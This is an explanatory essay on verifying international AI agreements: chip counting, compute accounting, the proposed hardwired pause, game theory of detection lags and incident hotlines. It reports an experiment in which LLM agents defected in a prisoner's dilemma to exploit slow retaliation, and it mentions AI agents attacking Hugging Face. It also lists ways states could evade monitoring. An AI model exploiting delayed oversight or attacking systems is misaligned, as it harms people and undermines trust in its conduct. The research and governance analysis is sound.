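AI chips are the closest thing to plutonium that an inspector could count. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how states could check uses of thousands of chips over several months, while leaving smaller uses alone. They divide the job much as the IAEA came to do after Iraq. For declared uses, inspectors must confirm that a model really came from the training run its developer describes, and that the model, data and code meet the rules. For undeclared uses, they must confirm that known data centres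 aren't doing anything undeclared and that nobody has hidden a data centre or a large scattered stock of chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips rather than searching for hidden data centres. Few factories make the chips, hidden data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. States would declare their chips, and inspectors would visit to count them and install cameras to check that none are removed. This needs no new technology, so governments could start immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

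Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. Servers around the world would send the chip messages and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. Somebody who extracted that key could use a different device to reply in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart expect that chips will need better protection against tampering before this method is reliable.

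New chips are the easier part, because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. A violator could still divert finished chips, which gets easier the fewer it needs. *Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post introducing the paper, raises the question of whether every rule has a size of training run below which governments can't enforce it. According to the paper, enforcement against chip diversion gets gradually harder as training runs get smaller, but doesn't break down at any particular size.

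*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that chips companies have already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China implies that around 3% of the world's compute, or over half a million H100-equivalents, is outside the normal records. China could declare those chips as part of a deal, but the United States would have no complete sales record to check the declaration against.

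### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can audit chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. Under this "compute accounting", a data centre's operator keeps a register of the jobs it runs and shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation. To test the register, inspectors rerun parts of some declared jobs and check whether they get the same results.

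Inspectors have little margin for error. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, or about 290 to 440 million chip-hours. The world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents could supply 150 billion chip-hours a year. If inspectors accounted for 99% of those hours, the other 1% would be enough for three to five such runs, or fewer if Astra's chips were faster than H100s. This is the same problem as at Rokkasho, although a violator would also have to combine small amounts of chip time from many places.

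Whether a violator could do that depends largely on how much data its chips need to exchange. Training requires chips to constantly send each other large updates, while a model that is only answering questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but restrict the group's connection to everything else. Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

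*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more doubtful. Chips with such limits built in don't exist yet, and start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, so a limit might still slow a violator down. But nobody has calculated which limit would prevent frontier training without hindering legitimate scientific computing.

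Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, three based on hardware and three on people. The table adds physical inspections and remote location checks from Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical inspections and cameras | How many chips a site has and whether they stay there | Usable now, with access |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know about | Usable now, effectiveness unclear |
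| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in a developer's account | Usable now, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | In use, but hard for others to confirm |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Needs more secure chips |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Could be added to existing chips after more research |
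| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to the total | Needs sensors and computers that both sides trust |
| Security features inside chips | A detailed log of what each chip did | Unsolved problems, and some chips may need replacing |

Several mediocre verification methods can work well in combination. If each of the six layers had a 20% chance of catching a violation and they worked independently, together they would have a 74% chance, almost enough when G = 36. But if one trick defeated all three hardware layers, the chance would fall to 49%. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" but also expect states to be able to get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress.

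A state could evade a rule by hiding chips, misreporting what declared chips are doing, spreading the work over many small sites or tampering with the monitoring equipment. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips, since 20 such sites would hold as many chips as Fithian's lower estimate for Astra. A state could also comply with the rule but advance by a method that it doesn't measure. For example, a cap on pretraining compute doesn't restrict better algorithms or later stages of training. Baker and colleagues accept that proving compliance with a technical rule does not prove that the rule makes anyone safer.

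If a rule depends on a model's test results, inspectors also have to know that they are testing the right model. Some Nvidia chips can already run code in a sealed environment that hides the data from the computer's owner. Both sides could approve the testing code before it runs there, and inspectors could confirm that the model being tested is the one the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined state, and the tests still miss many important properties.

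A 2024 estimate was that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant add-on for existing chips in less than two years. By July 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still described the hardware for enforcing limits as mostly policy proposals rather than designs that someone could build. Most work on monitoring is also at the research stage. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in the narrower task of proving that chips are only running approved models and not training new ones. She supports that work but warns against relying on it alone. The alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits, which is technically harder but would let some training continue.

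Baker and colleagues want companies and national AI institutes to run pilot programmes and invite experts to try to defeat them. In a report for IFP, an American think tank, Fist and colleagues recommend that the United States use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures while the national institutes build up the technical skills. The outside evaluators who have started work at Anthropic may provide useful experience, but Anthropic invited them, whereas an agreement between rivals needs methods that still work when the company or its government is trying to deceive the inspectors.

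### When checks reveal too much

Governments may refuse inspections even if they intend to comply. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a state has to see enough of its rival's weapons to be sure the rival is complying, but what it sees can also help it attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of transparency satisfies one side without endangering the other.

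Suppose that any inspections good enough to catch more than 60% of violations would also show a rival where to strike. When G = 4, the two sides need only a 25% chance of detection, so they can reach a deal. When G = 36, they need 75%, and no level of inspection is acceptable to both. They may keep racing even though each would prefer an agreement.

Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors searched the country for banned weapons, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, their targets included those services. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, but it obstructed the inspectors for years, which looked like proof that it was still hiding them. It did have reason to hide information that could be used to find and kill its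 leaders.

Confidential checks are designed to protect an AI developer's most obvious secrets, its model weights and training methods. Inspectors could rerun parts of a declared job on a computer that both sides guard, so that neither can copy the data. Some claims about what a chip has computed could also be checked with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Like the covers on New START's warheads, these methods are meant to let inspectors check a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. If they worked against a capable state, they would solve much of Coe and Vaynman's problem for this kind of secret.

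Inspectors who count chips learn where they are, and so which buildings to bomb or sabotage. This hardly matters for the largest data centres, because they are already visible by satellite. It matters more for military computers in protected sites, which a government would probably want to exempt. But an exemption would give a cheater somewhere to train models. Remote checks that reveal only a chip's general location would help.

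The monitoring equipment creates another danger, because a device that reads all the traffic between a rival's chips could be used for spying, and one that can also shut the chips down could be used as a weapon. Baker and colleagues want both sides to examine the devices thoroughly, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. These measures reduce the danger, but China and the United States would each still have to believe that its own experts could find anything the other's experts had hidden in a chip.

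*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes inspections that could start sooner but would expose much more secret information. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies, with read-only access to code, messages, work logs and records of computer use. They could check rules that can't be checked by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. But a Chinese inspector who had spent a year reading OpenAI's code would know a great deal about how to build its models, and read-only access wouldn't prevent that. Confidential hardware would expose less but isn't ready, so governments that want an agreement soon would have to accept either weaker checks or greater exposure of secrets.

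### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a way to rely less on monitoring how chips are used. Their "hardwired pause" would stop the production of chips that can train new frontier models, for perhaps ten years. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. As these became available, governments would phase out the older chips. Krueger, a co-author who also campaigns for an indefinite moratorium, says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that inference-only chips could not advance the frontier even if somebody stole or smuggled them.

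The idea makes verification easier. Inspectors at a chip factory learn how many chips it makes and what kind, but nothing about any developer's weights or methods, so Coe and Vaynman's problem is less severe. The factories also depend on equipment that is hard to hide. One of ASML's most advanced machines travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors all come from a single German company, Zeiss, according to a Mint article by three of the authors. Fithian told Nautilus that China has probably come closest to making everything itself but still needs foreign components.

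Limiting production also addresses a weakness in an ordinary pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that if compute keeps growing while everyone complies, a state that starts cheating later can take less time to reach the capability level at which the pause stopped development. If new chips can't train models, the hardware available to a cheater stops growing.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is pausing too, but not that they trust each other. A single country could not impose the plan on a superpower determined to keep building, although Fithian thinks supply controls could slow that superpower down a lot.

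The pause would still depend on the older checks at first. Inspectors would have to find millions of existing chips and make sure nobody trained on them until replacements arrived, and Fithian acknowledges that the tools for this are still being developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to displace old ones. Verification would therefore be hardest at the start, when the methods are least mature.

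Krueger reports that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. Fithian is optimistic because chips are expensive business equipment, and companies leave records when they make them, sell them and deduct them from their taxes. This argument is persuasive for American companies but less so for smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's figures amount to about 30 times the 0.1% that could go missing under the estimate.

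If inspectors found 99% of 17.1 million chips, a violator who collected all the rest would have 171,000, more than Fithian's lower estimate for Astra. If they found 99.9%, the violator would have about 17,000, and an Astra-sized run at the same speed would take two to three years. A violator trying to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, according to the article in Mint.

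Better algorithms would gradually reduce that safety margin. If the compute needed to train a given model fell by a third every year, after ten years a violator could match Astra in the original training time with about 1,700 chips. If it fell by two thirds every year, two chips would be enough. A pause might slow this progress by making experiments harder, and nobody knows whether either rate could continue for a decade. The authors say the length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient.

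Inference-only chips exist, but not for frontier models. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a chip from the Toronto company Taalas with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model built permanently into its circuits. The company claims that it produces about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second for each user, though independent tests have not confirmed this. The model has only 8 billion parameters, and at the same density a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips. *Hardwired* argues that such chips make little commercial sense while new models keep replacing old ones, and that a pause would remove this problem. However, if researchers found a dangerous flaw in a permanent model, its owners might have to replace the chips.

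AI could still become more capable and more dangerous if training stopped, because companies could run more copies of an approved model, let each copy work for longer and give it better software tools. *The Closing Window* lists this use of extra inference among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 needed large numbers and tools as well as skills learned in training, so deciding which models to approve would matter as much as banning new ones.

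Mint lists further problems. Companies whose models won approval could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. The plan might include scientific preserves where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work, but inspectors there would have to check the training itself, which is harder than verifying that no training takes place.

They also concede that leaders in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience for a long pause. They answer that governments are in a repeated game, so a government that cheats would lose future cooperation. This argument will not persuade a leader who expects one secret training run to end the rivalry.

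## What happens when violations are noticed late

The threat of losing future cooperation gets weaker the longer a violator expects to stay hidden. An agreement might fail even if inspectors eventually find every violation, because the violator keeps what it gained in the meantime.

### How long a lag an agreement can survive

In the first prisoner's dilemma above, a state gets 5 when it races alone (*T*), 3 when both sides hold back (*R*) and 1 when both race (*P*). Retaliation there began one period after a defection. Suppose instead that the cheat gets *T* for *L* periods before the other side responds, after which both race forever. With discount factor *d*, cheating is worth

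[*T*(1 − *d*ᴸ) + *P* × *d*ᴸ]/(1 − *d*),

and keeping the agreement is worth *R*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is therefore at least as good when

*d*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. If each period is a month and *d* is 0.9, the agreement holds with a lag of six months (0.9⁶ is 0.53) but not seven (0.9⁷ is 0.48). Keeping the agreement is worth 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 with a six-month lag and 30.9 with a seven-month lag.

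A monthly discount factor of 0.9 would be very low for a government in ordinary times, but it makes more sense for one that sees a 10% chance each month that somebody will reach AGI and end the contest. The table shows how the longest tolerable lag depends on the discount factor and on the gain from racing alone.

| Monthly discount factor | Longest lag if *T* = 5 | Longest lag if *T* = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
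| 0.8 | 3 months | 1 month |
| 0.9 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 0.95 | 13 months | 5 months |
| 0.98 | 34 months | 14 months |

As AGI gets closer, states and developers give less weight to future payoffs (*d* falls) and gain more from violating an agreement while others comply (*T* rises). If *d* drops from 0.95 to 0.9 per month while *T* goes from 5 to 9, the longest detection delay at which complying is still the better choice shrinks from 13 months to two.

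*L* runs from the start of the violation until the response takes effect, so it can be longer than the detection lag. If inspectors find a secret training run four months after it began, and governments spend three more months checking the evidence, asking for an explanation and restarting their own programmes, *L* is seven months.

An unpredictable lag before detection deters cheating better than a fixed one of the same average length. Suppose *d* is 0.9, *T* is 5 and inspectors have the same chance of exposing a violation every month. A one-in-nine chance is then enough to deter cheating, with an average lag of nine months, whereas a fixed lag of even seven months would be too long. The cheat values the early months most, so the risk of losing them outweighs the hope of staying hidden for years. This is a reason to prefer surprise inspections to an annual visit that a cheat can plan around.

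### Waiting before responding

Lags also cause misunderstandings. Suppose China finds out in March that the United States broke an agreement in January, and retaliates in April. If American leaders don't know what China has seen, they may mistake the retaliation for a new violation and retaliate in turn.

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) showed how patient players can sustain cooperation even when they notice violations late. Each player waits to respond until everyone is likely to have seen the same evidence.

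In the simplest case, news of any action arrives within, say, two months, and everyone knows this. The players then treat the calendar as three separate games, or "threads". The first consists of January, April, July and October, the second starts in February, and the third starts in March. A violation in January affects what the others do in April, July and October, but not in February or March. By April everyone has seen what happened in January, so each thread works like a game without lags.

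The drawback of waiting is that rounds within a thread are three months apart, so the discount factor in each thread is *d*³ instead of *d*. With a maximum lag of *K* months, it is *d* to the power *K* + 1. In the example above, this factor must be at least one half, the same limit as before, so waiting doesn't make longer lags tolerable. It does stop a lag from setting off a chain of mistaken retaliation.

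Fudenberg and colleagues proved that if players observe each other's actions after a bounded delay, sufficiently patient players can still achieve any outcome that patient players could achieve without the delay. The proof requires that players know when each action took place, as when two friends exchange gifts by post and can read the date on the postmark. An inspector who found an unauthorised AI model on a server would need equally reliable records of its training date.

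The result is harder to prove if a lag can be any length or some actions are never discovered. The proofs for those cases either limit the game to two players with almost perfect evidence or let all players send each other messages every period.

The players also face the same choices and payoffs in every round. Berwanger and van den Bogaard (2015), in *Games with Delays*, adapted the idea to games in which the situation changes as people play. The same situation may take arbitrarily long to recur, so it is hard to guarantee anything to players who discount the future. Their result covers players who care only about outcomes such as their long-run average payoff.

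This limits how far the theorem applies to an AI agreement. By April, both sides may have more chips and better models than in January, and the conditions they faced in January may never return. The theorem also requires patience, and governments that expect the contest to end within a year aren't patient enough.

### Experiments with slow and fast reactions

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how reaction time affects cooperation among students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and then switched partners, repeating this at least 32 times in a session. Each player earned 10 points if both cooperated and 4 or 8 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 14 or 18 and the other player earned nothing.

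In the continuous version, students could change their choice at any moment and saw their partner's changes almost at once. In a second version, the researchers split the minute into eight stages, and students learned their partner's choice only at the end of each. In a third, they learned it only at the end of the minute.

Once behaviour had settled, mutual cooperation averaged nearly 80% in continuous play, about 30% in games with eight stages, and zero in games with one stage. In follow-up sessions with two to 60 stages, cooperation rose almost linearly as the stages got shorter, and one-second stages produced nearly as much cooperation as continuous play.

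Both students knew when the minute would end, so by the backward reasoning that threatened agreements before AGI, they should have defected from the start. Friedman and Oprea explain why they didn't by looking at what a student loses by defecting too late. With payoffs of 14 and 4, a student who plans to cooperate until the last stage loses at most 8 points in a single stage, compared with defecting at the best moment. Spread over eight stages, the loss is one point, or five cents. Spread over 60 stages, it is less than a cent, so a student has little reason to defect first.

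The experiment's result is encouraging for agreements that both sides expect to end, as long as each can react quickly and the last stage isn't worth much more than the others. In a race to AGI, the last stage could be worth more than all the earlier ones combined. Shorter stages let the students both see and act sooner, so the experiment can't separate the effects of slow information from those of slow responses.

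Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, used language models instead of students. Two AI agents played a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 as above, choosing once a second for 60 seconds. Each choice took effect and became visible to the other agent after a fixed delay. The researchers told the agents about this delay, but instructed them only to maximise their own reward. They ran ten trials for each length of delay, with GPT-5-mini and with Claude Sonnet 4, and measured cooperation in the last 20 seconds.

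The agents cooperated most with no delay and least with a delay of five or ten seconds. Cooperation partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. In one trial with a five-second delay, an agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign that its opponent was patient, and defected again. Nishimoto and colleagues think moderate delays tempted both agents to defect and set off chains of retaliation. Longer delays made defection even more tempting but gave these chains less time to develop.

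The lag formula would predict a steady decline, so the recovery is surprising. It may partly reflect the agents' short memory, which covered only the last 15 seconds. With a 20-second delay, retaliation appeared 20 seconds after the defection that provoked it, so an agent never saw the two together. A minute also leaves little time for agents with a 20-second delay to respond to each other.

The experiment is very weak evidence about states. It used ten short trials per delay and one personality setting (agreeable, careless and anxious), while governments keep records for decades, consult allies and have intelligence services. It doesn't show that slow monitoring is safer than medium-speed monitoring. It is better evidence about AI agents, because the ones it tested exploited slow retaliation without being told to.

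### When a response comes too late

In all of these games, a late response still hurts the side that cheated. But a government that discovers a rival's secret AI programme after the rival has overtaken it may have no useful response left. The response window is the time after a violation starts during which the other side can still respond effectively. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan works out how this window changes during a pause.

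In his main example, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes development, it advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. The leader's methods account for 81% of its progress at first, but there is less to pick up as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

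Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its speed, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12, even if both countries had fully complied until then and the gap between their models had not changed.

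Countries need more monitoring when the window is shorter. In the example, each country gets 2.5 from lasting cooperation, 3.2 from a breakout that the other side doesn't answer in time, and 1 from an open race. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side finds out in time. By the formula above, the chance of timely detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, to deter violations.

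Each country gains 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, that buys a detection rate of about 5.6% a month, which takes 6.89 months to reach the 32% cumulative chance of detection needed to deter the follower. Gan calls these 6.89 months the critical window. If the follower can catch up any faster, enough monitoring to deter it costs more than the agreement is worth.

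| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of monitoring needed | Value of cooperation after that cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1, so cooperation is still the better choice at month 18 but not at month 24. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the two countries can no longer sustain the agreement voluntarily.

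A treaty with a fixed deadline for detecting violations could become useless without anyone noticing. Detecting a violation within ten months is soon enough if the follower cheats at the start. But if it starts cheating at month 12, it overtakes the leader before the ten months are up. By month 24, even a four-month lag in detection, as long as Anthropic held back Mythos, would use up 70% of the time before the follower overtakes the leader.

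### Making the agreement last longer

Countries could gain time by monitoring more cheaply, responding faster or making cooperation more valuable. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time in the main example.

| Change | Catch-up time needed | Last month at which cooperation holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
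| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. The model stops applying then, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up.

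A two-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement by eight months. Governments could avoid some of this delay by agreeing in advance what counts as proof and keeping staff and hardware ready for a restart. But a programme that can restart overnight would also make it easier for its owner to cheat.

In the simulation, matched safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk he assumes when calculating the payoffs, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries then have less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so the agreement lasts 6.6 months longer. The gain disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27%.

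### How much depends on the assumptions

These dates depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Three of the assumptions come from a scenario in *How to Pace the US Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation: the follower's six-month lag, its 12-month catch-up time, and the 18 months AI takes at full speed to go from automating programming to surpassing human experts in every field. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself, and he says no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and strategic control.

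He wants to test the agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, another proposal from the AI Futures Project. The United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. For the pause to last those five years, cooperation would have to hold more than three times as long as it does in the main example.

Some of the assumptions make an agreement look easier than it would be. One is that the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. China has about 14% as much compute as the United States, according to Epoch AI's figures. If China used the same share of its compute for research as the United States and learned nothing from American models, a formula in *Agreements Have a Clock* gives an initial catch-up time of about ten months, and cooperation would end around month eight. It would end sooner if China also learned from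 American models.

Rivals with equal capability and compute have even less time. Neither has to catch up first, so how long cooperation lasts depends on how large a lead would settle the contest. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is enough, cooperation fails from the start at the assumed monitoring cost. If it takes a 12-month lead, cooperation holds until month 12.4.

In the model, monitoring that is enough to deter a follower from cheating would still leave it a 68% chance of succeeding if it cheated anyway. To reduce that chance to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, at a cost to each of about 5.2, more than three times what each gains from cooperating.

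The model may also overstate the danger by assuming that the leader has lost once the follower passes the leader's paused models. When Gan simulated a follower that cheated from the first day while the leader waited all 36 months, the leader still reached AI that surpasses experts first after it restarted. How soon the follower passes the paused models therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for a cyberattack. If only finishing first counts, the follower gains much less by cheating.

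More danger can also make the agreement harder to enforce. The payoffs are based on a 40% risk of catastrophe when both countries race, but the risk in the underlying scenario is 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart doesn't deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable, but cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

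The time countries had to respond got shorter in every variation that gave them any. In the main result, cooperation ended at month 18.9, and doubling the length of the 18-month sprint moved that only to month 19.1. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a pause will need more monitoring over time if compute keeps growing, but not to plan around any particular month.

### Finding out that a rival has stopped

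If developers expect violations to be noticed late, they may never start a pause. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and models the problem they describe.

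In this model, two firms develop AI at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends when both firms have stopped. In an earlier model by the same researchers, capabilities were hidden, a firm could pause and resume, and a deployed AI system stayed dangerous until safety caught up. In the new model, a firm may learn late that its rival has stopped, rather than that its rival has cheated.

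For example, suppose each year of a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 40%, and each year of its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 30%. The annual risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by 10 percentage points with each year of progress.

If the firms could commit to stopping together, they would stop after one year, when the risk reaches the 10% growth they get from advancing side by side. But if one firm stopped then, the other would still gain 40% a year by continuing alone. If each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped, both stop after four years, when the risk reaches 40%. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

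Perfect monitoring therefore limits the race but doesn't remove the competition behind it. When monitoring is slower, a firm's rival keeps advancing until it learns that the firm has stopped. If this takes too long, neither firm gains by stopping first, and it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster. If the delay is shorter, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped. The race then continues past the four-year point. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under certain conditions, the extra time is at most roughly proportional to the average lag.

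In this version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that will never stop. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they trust each other a lot, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects.

Faster monitoring can backfire at intermediate speeds. A firm that will soon learn of its rival's decision loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. If both firms reason this way, neither stops early. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when monitoring is fast enough that the rival will notice and follow almost at once.

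Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed the paper in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), and concluded that slowing AI down will require companies to share information about their progress, along with tools to verify that information and the slowdown. The model's results support his view that very fast monitoring is valuable, but modestly faster monitoring might only encourage each side to wait for the other.

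Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China. If so, the two governments should have inspectors in place before a pause begins. Inspectors who arrived months later could still catch violations, but each government would have had to stop without knowing whether the other had stopped too.

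## How governments warn each other of incidents

An AI system can break into another country's networks by accident. That country would have to guess whether its rival had ordered the attack, and might retaliate before anyone found the cause. Governments can try to prevent this with an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. The line can carry a message in seconds, but most of the difficulty comes before someone sends the message and after it arrives.

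### Messages and common knowledge

Computer scientists illustrate the limits of messages with the coordinated-attack problem. Two allied generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

One general sends another a message proposing to attack at dawn. He wants to know that it arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. The second general then doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so the first has to confirm that too. Each message that arrives adds another layer of "he knows that I know", but common knowledge requires infinitely many layers.

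No plan can therefore guarantee that both generals attack together. If any plan could, there would be one that needed the fewest messages. In that plan, the general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, so he attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost, or his ally would attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used the fewest messages.

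Two governments may fail to act together even if each needs only good odds, rather than a guarantee, that the other will act. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with his electronic mail game. In a version with governments A and B, there is a 20% chance that a swarm of AI agents is spreading through both countries' networks, and only A can detect it. If there is a swarm and both governments shut down the affected networks, each gains 2. A government that shuts down alone, or when there is no swarm, loses 4. A government that does nothing gets 0. Shutting down is worthwhile only for a government that is more than two thirds sure the other will do the same.

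When government A detects a swarm, its computer automatically sends a warning to government B's computer, which sends back a confirmation. The two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one fails to arrive, as 10% of messages do. Each government sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

If B has heard nothing, it puts the chance of a swarm at about 2% and does nothing. Suppose A has sent a warning and received no confirmation. Either the warning was lost (10%) or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (9%). That makes it 53% likely that the warning was lost, in which case B does nothing. A can be at most 47% sure that B will act, so it does nothing either. B faces the same odds after it has confirmed the warning and heard nothing back. The same reasoning applies after each further confirmation, so neither government shuts anything down, even after 100 of them.

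A more reliable line does not change the result. If only 1% of messages fail, the exchange runs to 100 messages on average, but a government waiting for a reply must still put the chance that its last message failed at just over 50%.

### Why governments coordinate anyway

Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that a player whose screen showed 17 messages would refuse to act. People rarely reason through that many steps, and they may get better results because they don't.

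Endless confirmations are also part of the problem. Suppose A and B agree in advance that A will send one warning and shut down its networks, and that B will shut down its own if the warning arrives. B won't confirm, so A won't be waiting for a reply. A's expected gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, compared with zero in the original game. The plan is worthwhile for A as long as its loss from acting alone is less than 18. The two governments still lack common knowledge, but they have agreed which message is the last and that A bears the risk of it not arriving.

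A live conversation also helps create common knowledge, because each side hears the other respond. Many warnings don't require joint action. A government that learns of a security flaw in one of its websites can fix it regardless of what anyone else knows. Common knowledge matters most when each side's best response depends on the other's, as when two militaries are deciding whether to stand down.

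### Moscow, Washington and Beijing

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders negotiated through messages that could take hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that a Western Union messenger collected the embassy's coded cables by bicycle. On 26 October, Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles if President John F. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. Washington needed about 12 hours to receive and decode the letter. Before Kennedy had answered, Moscow broadcast a tougher demand that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey, and Kennedy's advisers had to work out which message reflected Soviet policy. Khrushchev announced his final acceptance on the radio because the official route was too slow.

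The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. The line used teleprinters, although it is popularly imagined as a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate carefully. The agreement required each government to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Operators tested the line every hour.

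In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the Washington–Moscow hotline to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to help it. Soviet forces could see the aircraft but could not see their purpose, which Johnson's message explained. Nobody can know whether they would have misread the flight without it.

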